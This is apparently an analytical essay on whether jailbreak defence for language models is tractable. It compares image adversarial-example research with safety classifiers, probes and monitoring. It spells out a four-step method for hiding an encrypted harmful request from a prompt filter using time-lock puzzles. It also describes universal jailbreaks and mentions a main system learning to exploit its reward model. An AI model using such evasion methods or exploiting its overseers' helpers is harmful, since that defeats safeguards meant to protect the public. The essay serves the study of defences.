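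This classifier is impractical because nobody can carry out the search exactly for a large neural network. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of test-time computation, was limiting robust classifiers. An unusually good detector would therefore be almost as surprising as an unusually good classifier. He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at half the distance gives an inefficient detector at the full distance.

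He used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45. The best real classifier reached 30% at that radius. Most of the designers had not tested their detectors with adaptive attacks.

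Certified results, which no attack can overturn, closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. With current methods, letting a model refuse inputs seems to roughly double the radius at which it can reach similar accuracy. Adversarially trained classifiers scored 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255 at the time, so the same doubling would have added less than 20 points at 8/255.

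The proof needs a true distance, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the image problem, the system must also label the same photographs that the attacker starts from. A jailbreaker starts from a harmful request, which the system should refuse anyway, and the harmless requests come from other people. An attacker gains nothing by making a harmless question look dangerous, so a safety classifier only has to resist attempts to make harmful requests look harmless.

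Even so, refusal alone does not explain the later success. Redwood's filter was free to reject harmless sentences, and contractors with software tools still got past it within half an hour on average.

### A proof that some filters must fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no external prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

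The puzzle is to find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. The solver has to start with r and square t times in a row, and using more computers does not help. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

For example, take n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times, keeping only the remainder each time, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. With enormous primes and a large t, the shortcut is still quick, but the squaring takes as long as the maker wants.

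An attacker can use such a puzzle to smuggle a request past a filter:

1. Encrypt the harmful request, using the solution to the puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request can together look like random bits.
2. Take a small language model that writes harmless prompts. It normally makes random choices between words, so give it these bits in place of random ones. It writes an ordinary-looking prompt whose wording encodes the bits.
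3. Send the prompt. The filter cannot distinguish it from a harmless one without solving the puzzle, and it does not have time.
4. The main model has more time. It recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

Ball and colleagues built a model that carries out the last step, and they concede its behaviour may be contrived. Their theorem shows that such a model can exist, which rules out a guarantee covering every model, but not that any model on sale would behave this way. They reply that flaws that looked artificial have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, a thief used a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical oddity to steal over $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform.

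They also assume that the filter is weaker than the model. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) calls this a central assumption of systems with external filters. The assumption roughly fits Anthropic's filter, which adds very little compute. Stronger versions of the theorem cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

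The theorem does not cover filters that use the model's internals, so it only partly applies to Anthropic's 2026 system, which includes a probe on the model's activations. If a model decrypted a hidden request, some trace of it would probably appear in those activations, though a probe might not recognise the trace.

Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter checking the model's replies can fail to recognise harmful output even if it uses more computation than the model. For this theorem, they construct the definition of harm as well as the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the proof as replacing one system and its definition of harm with a new pair, under which replies to previously harmless prompts count as harmful.

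Ball and colleagues note that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Some harms are hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Weapons instructions for a novice are closer to the easy case, because the novice has to be able to understand them.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) rules out a different kind of guarantee, that a guardrail will block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. Anthropic had never aimed for a perfect filter, and the paper makes clear that its result does not show guardrails are ineffective.

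### One kind of harm, and one attack for all questions

The 2025 prototype passed only because the bounty required a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten questions. No single report that Anthropic counted answered all ten, although the reports together did. Image benchmarks let the attacker design a new change for each photograph, and by that standard the bounty's attackers had succeeded on all ten questions.

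An image benchmark with a universal standard would test whether one fixed pattern, added to any photograph, fools the classifier most of the time. Classifiers would look more robust on this test because the attacker's task would be harder. So part of the gap between the two fields comes from their different definitions of failure. The universal standard is still reasonable for the novice that Anthropic had in mind.

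Limiting the defence to one kind of harm also helped. The UK AI Security Institute usually found the same models much easier to jailbreak on topics other than biological misuse. This is the closest evidence to a controlled comparison, because the company, the secret weights and the power to ban users are the same for every topic.

Schwinn and colleagues add that language gives the defender something to check after the model has answered. An image classifier that wrongly answers "guacamole" gives the same output as one shown real guacamole, so the output contains no sign of the attack. But a successful jailbreak has to produce harmful text, which a second classifier can check. When Anthropic reran the bounty's prompts, the output classifier stopped most of the attacks that had got past the input classifier.

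These three differences, together with secret weights, probably explain most of the success. Refusal mattered because the harm was narrow enough that strict thresholds had little downside. Redwood's attackers needed the classifier to miss only one injury, could see its score, and faced a small model trained on few attacks.

### Are the gains real?

In a paper released just after Anthropic's first results, Rando and colleagues warned of another wasted decade. They have not become more optimistic, and for ICML 2026 they gave the paper a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Two of the four, Rando and Carlini, now work at Anthropic.

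"Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" argues that problems about language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that uses a filter similar to this judge can score almost perfectly by blocking the answers the judge would have flagged, even if both miss the same harmful ones. People still find the best attacks by hand, so there is no equivalent of running PGD on every new defence. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams that test the "same" system may be testing different ones.

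If they are right, some of the apparent progress could come from weaker testing. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack on one model with small changes to the setup, such as prompt format and numerical precision, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Two popular automated judges, compared on more than five million responses, differed by up to 25% on particular attacks. Many test sets are also small. With 150 prompts, a measured success rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 58%.

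Errors like these could create or hide the whole difference between two academic defences, but they are too small to explain why the AI Security Institute needed 40 times as long to jailbreak one system as another. Beyer and colleagues grant that small tests can detect large effects. The Institute's testers and Anthropic's bounty hunters also adapted their attacks to the defence, whereas many academic tests use fixed attacks.

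The lack of white-box testing is a more serious problem. Thermometer encoding, one of the failed image defences, looked more than twice as robust under a black-box attack as it did once attackers used its weights properly. The attackers in Anthropic's published tests did not have the classifiers' weights, so the classifiers could have a similar weakness. Customers do not have the weights either, but better black-box attacks might find it.

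Rando and colleagues respond to four hopeful views. One is that the field looks worse only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They consider this a fair reading, but still think researchers learn more from problems with exact definitions.

Another argument is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop because a chatbot must never give certain answers, whatever the context, whereas a classifier must still recognise real guacamole. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful question into innocent-looking ones. They also compare methods that look for bad behaviour in a model's internal activity to the image detectors that failed, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's probe. Their reply is strongest against a promise to stop every harmful answer. Preventing any single strategy from working across a whole set of weapons questions is easier, and the results since 2025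 support optimism about that narrower goal.

Some people think that layers of defence can lower the risk enough without solving the problem. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers have clearly protected users, and cite Constitutional Classifiers as an example. But they object that outsiders cannot rigorously test complicated, secret systems, and that this has led to serious security failures in other fields.

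Finally, they accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they think worst-case security has barely improved. The AI Security Institute's record of universal jailbreaks supports this view. But looking only at the worst case leaves out a large increase in the expert work an attack takes, from minutes to hours.

Schwinn and colleagues make a similar diagnosis and propose that researchers study smaller problems they can measure. A test could check whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a simple program can detect without a judge. Or researchers could train a model to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a hidden phrase, so they know a successful attack exists. The main drawback, they acknowledge, is that real attackers face whole systems of filters and monitoring, and success on a simplified task could give false confidence.

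Anthropic's formulation follows half of this advice. It covers one kind of harm, with fixed questions and written grading rules, but outsiders can't rerun the test on the same system.

### How the costs grow

A defence that only makes attacks harder will fail if attacks become easier faster than defences improve. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured this for language models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They mostly used tasks with clear answers, such as spotting spam, so nobody had to judge whether an output was harmful. The attacker added a short string of tokens to a message, and the defender used adversarial training.

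At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed more compute to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. If both sides keep doubling their compute, the attacker's success rate therefore rises. However, larger models took more compute to attack, and the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

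Another test used an attack that the training had not covered. Large models kept most of their robustness when the attack string moved from the end of the message to a point 90% of the way through, but no model reliably kept it when the string moved to the beginning. A defender who trains on known attacks may therefore do well in a cost comparison and still fail against a new kind of attack.

An attacker's effort also goes further with a universal jailbreak. Howe and colleagues' attacker had to search again for each message, while everyone can use a universal jailbreak that one person finds. That makes bans and quick patches more valuable, because they shorten the time that a hard-to-find attack stays useful.

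Developers can also use more compute when the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI models reason for longer, without any adversarial training. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while planted text tried to make it answer 42. Attacks on tasks like this, which have one clear right answer, succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases almost never succeeded.

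Longer reasoning did not help in the same way with requests for harmful information. The attacking program reworded these requests until answering them no longer clearly broke the rules, which supports the argument that defining harm is a large part of the problem. In a separate test, 40 human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, a real gain but only about a doubling, like Redwood's.

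The gain from longer reasoning can also depend on keeping the intermediate steps secret. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning made models less robust when attackers had access to those steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so developers may still need to train models on adversarial examples first.

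The attacker's tools also matter. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). Attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. This favours companies with the strongest models, as long as attackers have to rely on weaker ones.

More compute has helped image classifiers too. Zaremba and colleagues cite a network with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples, that kept 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. That is about nine percentage points above the best model in the RobustBench ranking. It is still far from solving the image problem, where the test gives the attacker the model's weights and unlimited time.

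### Scientific and operational success

Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers should say whether a paper is about real-world security or scientific understanding, and that others should judge it accordingly. By that standard, the defence against universal jailbreaks is mainly a success in real-world security. Anthropic made one kind of misuse much harder, with drawbacks its customers could accept, partly by using advantages unrelated to understanding why models fail, such as secret weights. Some of the findings are scientific, however. For example, researchers could use open models to test the finding that a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes.

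The clearest scientific success of the image work is certified robustness, where researchers proved exact guarantees and, for some methods, exact limits. Adversarial training also made measurable, reproducible progress. Neither made image classifiers secure against an attacker who goes outside the perturbation ball, the set of small image changes the defense is meant to withstand.

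## Was slow progress evidence of intractability?

By 2023 researchers had ten years of results on images and few on language models, so people deciding whether robustness deserved more effort relied mostly on the image results. FAR.AI gave the most explicit judgement that March in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, describing robustness as a crowded field with "only modest progress (low to medium tractability)" and advising people to be selective about joining it.

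### FAR.AI's forecast

FAR.AI was concerned about powerful AI systems that could exploit the weaker helper systems used to train or check them, more than about customers trying to jailbreak chatbots. Many plans for making powerful systems safe rely on such helpers. One common helper is a reward model, which learns from people's ratings and then scores the main system's answers. Training pushes the main system towards answers that score well, so if the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, the main system tends to learn to produce them.

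Developers could respond by making the helpers robust, or by finding training methods that still work when the helpers have weaknesses. FAR.AI preferred the second option, which it called fault tolerance, because few people were working on it and it seemed plausibly tractable. It suggested returning the main system to an earlier saved version from time to time and retraining it with the latest helper, so that the helper would only have to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. It also suggested using several independent helpers of different kinds, so that at least one might raise an alarm.

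FAR.AI also estimated when somebody would solve robustness, relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that reshapes the whole economy.

| Robustness is solved | FAR.AI's probability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | A new idea, or gradual gains as models become more capable |
| After transformative AI | 45% | Far more money for the problem, and AI that speeds up research |
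| Never | 35% | Progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders |

These numbers give a 65% chance of an eventual solution. FAR.AI's rating therefore reflected the time and effort a solution would take, and left open that the problem was solvable. Because the previous decade had produced so little, FAR.AI thought a solution within the next decade was unlikely, which mattered to people who expected transformative AI soon.

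FAR.AI set a low bar for "solved". Nobody should be able to exploit a system in practice to cause a catastrophe, but smaller failures were acceptable. The bar allowed for an attacker who could permanently trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade. It also allowed for one who could divert most of the AI's resources for a while, as long as the damage was not permanent and the attacker eventually ran out of exploits.

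Most of FAR.AI's evidence concerned a much higher bar than its own definition, the accuracy of image classifiers when an attacker can make small changes to the image. A classifier can fail on a quarter of attacked photographs without causing a catastrophe, so these results are weak evidence about whether anyone could meet the definition. FAR.AI acknowledged this near the end of the post, with the example of a self-driving car that earns 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for crashing, and wrongly earns 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers. Someone could use the stickers to waste the passenger's time but not to cause a crash.

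Redwood's injury classifier and FAR.AI's own attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, were two pieces of evidence that did not come from images. FAR.AI trained an opponent with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any human. A later opponent won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, far more than the 2,000 or so that make it strongly superhuman. FAR.AI had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they learn by playing to win against an opponent.

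The Go result is good evidence that ability does not automatically bring robustness. But defence is hard in Go for some of the same reasons it is hard with images, since KataGo has to find a good reply to every position and cannot decline to play.

### Carlini's advice on choosing a problem

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers to choose problems that are not "a strict superset of the adversarial example problem". Any solution to such a problem would also solve the adversarial example problem, so it must be at least as hard. One example is guaranteeing that no picture could ever mislead a chatbot that accepts pictures. Carlini thought researchers had many ways to avoid such problems, but they had to look for one while designing the problem.

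Gleave asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might be, because an image classifier receives around a million continuous values, whereas a prompt might contain a thousand words, each from a list of about 100,000. He was more worried about testing the defences. He could find out in two days whether an image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

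In *Position*, the later version of their warning about another wasted decade, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that if researchers can't make progress on carefully scoped formal problems, there is little hope for the fuzzier problems of language model security. This follows for a goal that includes the formal problem, such as protection against every possible attack, but not for a narrower goal such as stopping universal jailbreaks, because a system could meet that goal and still mislabel photographs.

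Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) described image robustness as "largely unsolved for a decade". It recommended combining defences against jailbreaks with other protections instead of relying on those defences alone.

### Working on it anyway

Some people who worried about misuse thought slow progress was a reason to put more effort into robustness. They argued that if companies were about to sell models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody was on course to make those models refuse reliably, the field needed more people. That argument works only if more people would make a difference, so its supporters added that earlier research had mostly studied attackers who knew everything about the model and could make only tiny changes to its inputs. Few people had studied how a company could defend a model by monitoring its customers,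 banning suspicious ones and fixing weaknesses as they appeared. Supporters also pointed out that an imperfect defence would still stop attackers with little skill.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* began as a reply to that argument, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of it, agreed that a company had to prevent catastrophic misuse, but thought it could do so with models no more robust than those two. He assumed that a group of non-experts would need hundreds or thousands of answers to build a biological weapon, so the company wouldn't have to block every harmful request. Catching one would be enough to ban the user and call the police.

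Suppose that human reviewers can read the 0.1% of biology requests that an automated monitor finds most suspicious, and that the monitor flags a skilled attacker's request only 5% of the time. The chance of catching an attacker within 100 requests is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The result depends on the number of requests. If 10 answers were enough, the same monitor would catch the attacker only 40% of the time. The result also depends on the number of attackers. If 200 people tried, about one would be expected to get through. Greenblatt suggested that the company shut down the service or spend much more on monitoring once it had more than three open investigations into its users.

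The calculation also assumes that the 100 requests are separate chances to catch the attacker. Someone who found a wording that fooled the monitor every time could keep using it, and the chance of catching them might stay close to 5%, which is why universal jailbreaks matter. Greenblatt mainly hoped that attackers would be banned before they found a wording that worked on several different monitors, and he wanted expert testers to check whether this would happen.

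Stanislav Fort, a machine learning researcher, argued for working on the image problem itself. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) traces adversarial examples to a mismatch between how people classify pictures and what a network learns from labelled ones. The two agree on almost every picture, but an attacker can look for the exceptions. Fort thought that teaching an AI system human values would run into the same difficulty. In a November 2024 lecture, he called adversarial attacks "a baby version" of the alignment problem. He argued that researchers would have to solve the smaller problem before they could solve the larger one, and that they could measure progress on the smaller one well.

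Carlini and Fort therefore agreed that alignment might contain a problem like adversarial robustness in images. Carlini took this as a reason to look for a different problem, while Fort thought it was a reason to solve the image problem. Fort was also more hopeful because he thought most researchers had been refining adversarial training and few had rethought how networks process images.

### What became of Fort's defence

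Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence has two parts. The network receives each picture at several resolutions at once, with random noise and small shifts. It also combines predictions from its internal layers, because when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers often still classify it as a dog. To stop a single fooled layer from dominating the result, a step called CrossMax adjusts the layers' scores and, in the released code, takes the third-highest score for each class.

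"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training, using an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Adding light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%, better than any earlier result. Attacks on the model also changed images in ways that made sense to people, which the paper presented as a sign of robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that CrossMax was masking the gradient. They trained the defence with the released code, without adversarial training, and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. Each row after the plain PGD attack adds one change to the row above.

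| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy with a simple average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the random noise and shifts | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues first reported that their attack cut accuracy almost to zero, but the attack had a bug. It ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The changes could therefore grow to 160/255, enough to ruin the image for a human viewer too. Fort found the mistake when he tried to reproduce the attack, and the team corrected its paper. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort,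 2025) gives a preliminary accuracy under attack of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, which is still less than half the original 48%.

Fort had hoped that new ideas about vision would bring quick progress, but his defence failed, as most earlier ones had. One failure doesn't refute his argument for working on the problem. By Zhang and colleagues' count, his defence would have been only the fourth approach to image robustness to hold up, after adversarial training, certification from bounds on the network, and randomized smoothing.

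### How much should 9,000 papers change someone's mind?

A made-up example shows how much the answer depends on quantities that nobody had measured. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that the image problem is solvable. If it is, they expect an average of one success per 3,000 useful papers. If it isn't, no number of papers will help.

When the problem is solvable, the chance that n useful papers all fail is e^(−n/3,000). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the problem is solvable after n failures is

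P = 0.5 × e^(−n/3,000) / (0.5 × e^(−n/3,000) + 0.5)

If all 9,000 papers were useful, e^(−3) is about 0.05 and P is 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. But many of those papers were about attacks or other topics, and many defences were variants of one another or had never worked. If only a tenth were useful, n is 900, e^(−0.3) is about 0.74, and P is about 43%. The same 9,000 papers could therefore be strong evidence that the problem is unsolvable or almost no evidence, depending on how many were useful.

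Suppose the same person thinks jailbreak defence is 80% likely to be tractable if the image problem is solvable and 40% likely if it isn't. With P at 50%, their credence that jailbreak defence is tractable starts at 60%. If P falls to 5%, it drops to 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 40%, or 42%. If P falls only to 43%, it drops to 57%.

The last column of the table applies Carlini's warning. If the new problem contains the image problem, the 40% becomes zero.

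| Useful papers without success | Image problem solvable | Jailbreak defence tractable | A problem that contains the image problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 900 | 43% | 57% | 34% |
| 9,000 | 5% | 42% | 4% |

The person in this example gave jailbreak defence a 40% chance if the image problem were hopeless, so their estimate stays above 40% even on the most pessimistic reading of the image record. Someone else might have put that number at 10%. Counting papers can't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about how much the two problems have in common.

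The example also assumes that a solvable problem would take about 3,000 useful papers to solve. Someone who expected it to take 30,000 would still give the problem a 43% chance of being solvable after 9,000 useful papers had failed to solve it. Slow progress is therefore strong evidence against easy solutions but much weaker evidence against hard ones.

### Many papers, few ideas

The formula treats each paper as a separate attempt, but papers that share an idea tend to fail together. Suppose the 9,000 papers explored only 30 different ideas, each with a 3% chance of success if the problem was solvable. The chance that all 30 failed would be 0.97³⁰, or 40%, and the credence that the problem was solvable would fall from 50% to 29%. The number 30 is a guess, but the surviving methods come from only three families, and most published defences reused a few themes, such as filtering the image,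 adding randomness, or combining several networks.

Fort's defence also combined older ideas that had failed, including random changes to the input and voting among layers. Zhang and colleagues didn't think those failures were a reason to dismiss it. Adversarial training succeeded when researchers carefully repeated something that others had earlier tried and wrongly rejected. A failed attempt is weaker evidence against an idea when the researchers made mistakes, and the literature on image defences contains many.

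Shared ideas can also make the record look too hopeful. Dozens of variants of adversarial training together raised benchmark scores, but if that method has a ceiling near 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimated, they will all stall near it. Their gains are little evidence of whether a different method could go further.

### Partial progress and a moving target

The example has no partial successes, but robust accuracy did improve. Carlini's list grew from over 1,000 papers in August 2019 to over 9,000 by 2024, a little more than three doublings. From 2018 to 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47% to about 74%. The share of images misclassified under attack therefore fell by about half, or about a fifth with each doubling of the literature.

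On the 80,000 Hours scale, solving a fifth of a problem with each doubling of effort would score between 6 and 7 out of 8. This estimate overstates the papers' contribution, because much of the gain came from more computation and other people's image generators. The dates also don't match exactly. Still, the benchmark was fairly tractable by that measure, and someone who called robustness intractable must have had a larger problem in mind, such as security against real attackers.

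Progress on that larger problem was much slower. FAR.AI was right that attacks on machine learning systems were often alarmingly easy, while finding a serious flaw in a major operating system had become difficult over the years. Software security is a useful comparison because nobody has solved it, yet people would still call it tractable, since decades of work have put the most damaging attacks out of reach of most attackers.

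Researchers also lacked a standard test of robustness until AutoAttack in 2020, so someone judging the field in 2023 had only about three years of reliable measurements, a short record for predicting the next decade.

Perfect accuracy on the benchmark may also have been the wrong target, because an attack can change what an image appears to show. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed an audience two pictures that an attack had changed by no more than 8/255, along with a short list of possible labels. The audience mostly called a house a road and a sea a mountain, as his model had. Two hand-picked pictures are weak evidence on their own, but they fit Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer match their labels. Part of the remaining gap on the benchmark is therefore not evidence of intractability.

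### Crowding and tractability

FAR.AI rated crowding separately from tractability, as is standard, but the two are easy to confuse. If one problem has 5,000 researchers and another has 50, and each doubling of researchers would solve a tenth of either, the two problems are equally tractable. But 100 new people would solve about 0.3% of the first problem and about 16% of the second. A funder who sees how little each new paper adds in the crowded field might call that problem intractable, and so count crowding against it under both ratings.

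The number of papers about images says almost nothing about how crowded the work on language models was. Redwood's injury project began with about six people. FAR.AI noted that people concerned with human extinction had paid robustness little attention, and that they might therefore still find neglected parts of it. It listed several directions that seemed underexplored:

- realistic attackers, including those who are not limited to small changes
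- large language models and superhuman game-playing systems
- adversarial training for limited guarantees, such as avoiding catastrophic outcomes

The last of these is close to the formulation Anthropic chose two years later. FAR.AI had rated the field low-to-medium overall and, in the same post, pointed to the part where the largest gains would come. These two judgments are consistent, but a reader who remembered only the overall rating would have avoided the promising part as well.

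FAR.AI's researchers soon produced evidence that one part was tractable. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) describes experiments with text classifiers that detect spam or harmful answers. Making the model about 1,000 times larger cut an attack's success rate on the spam task from roughly 90% to 10%, but helped much less on some other tasks. Adversarial training was far more efficient than increasing model size, and Gleave called the approach "pretty tractable". But he thought attackers still had the advantage overall, because defenders had to use orders of magnitude more compute than attackers.

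### The comparison with cryptography

FAR.AI's hope for a solution after transformative AI rested partly on the history of cryptography. People have used ciphers for thousands of years, and for most of that time other people broke them. In the Second World War, both sides read many of each other's messages. The Data Encryption Standard appeared in 1975 and was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, dates from 2001, and nobody has found a practical way to break it.

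Someone who applied the formula for useful papers to ciphers in 1940 would have wrongly concluded that secure encryption was almost certainly impossible. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but in cryptography the chance rose sharply once people had the right mathematics and computers to run it on. A long run of failures is weaker evidence about the future when the methods are about to change, and FAR.AI expected AI itself to change the methods of robustness research.

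The comparison is also weaker because nobody has found a defense for machine learning comparable to lengthening an encryption key. DES has 56-bit keys, and the shortest AES keys have 128 bits, so an attacker who tries every key has 2⁷² times as many to test, or about 5 billion trillion. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the computation needed for encryption. In Gleave's experiments with adversarial training, the defender's compute had to rise at least as fast as the attacker's.

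Cryptographers also design the function they want to protect, so they can choose one with a simple mathematical structure and no exceptions. A classifier has to reproduce human judgements that nobody can write down exactly, such as what counts as a cat or as dangerous chemistry. Past success with ciphers shows that a field can recover after centuries of failure, but it gives little reason to expect that adversarial robustness will.

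Cryptographers also succeeded with a limited guarantee. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break AES by trying every key, but AES makes that search impractically long. Measuring a chatbot's defences by the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak sets a similar goal, although the hours needed so far are tiny by the standards of cryptography.

### What people could have known in 2023

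The success of safety classifiers after 2025 makes a change of formulation look like an obvious choice. In 2023 the evidence was mixed, but several findings already pointed towards it:

- Carlini and colleagues had conceded in 2019 that the standard perturbation balls did not describe real attackers well.
- In 2020 Carlini had complained that reviewers rejected good papers about restricted attackers. If so, the shortage of results on narrower problems reflected what journals and conferences would publish, and nobody could infer that those problems were hard.
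- Certified accuracy at small ℓ2 radii, an exact and limited goal, had risen much faster than general robustness.
- Redwood's filter had shown in 2022 that the freedom to refuse could be worth a lot in the right task.
- Ziegler had published specific reasons for thinking Redwood's result understated what was possible.

Other findings were less encouraging. The image detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined failed, which suggested that a separate filter would be as easy to fool as the model behind it. Tramèr's theorem limited how much the option to reject inputs could help on images, and contractors had quickly beaten Redwood's final classifier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that near-gibberish strings found by attacking open models also worked on closed ones. A company therefore couldn't assume that keeping its weights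 secret would protect its model.

Someone weighing this evidence in 2023 had no good reason to predict that, within two years, experts would need many hours to find a universal jailbreak. It would have been reasonable to put the chance that narrow jailbreak defence was tractable at around 50% or somewhat lower. But the choice of what to work on also depends on how much effort it takes to find out whether a problem is tractable. Repeating Redwood's small project with a larger model, more attack examples and a narrower kind of harm would have taken very little effort compared with what researchers were already putting into work on images.
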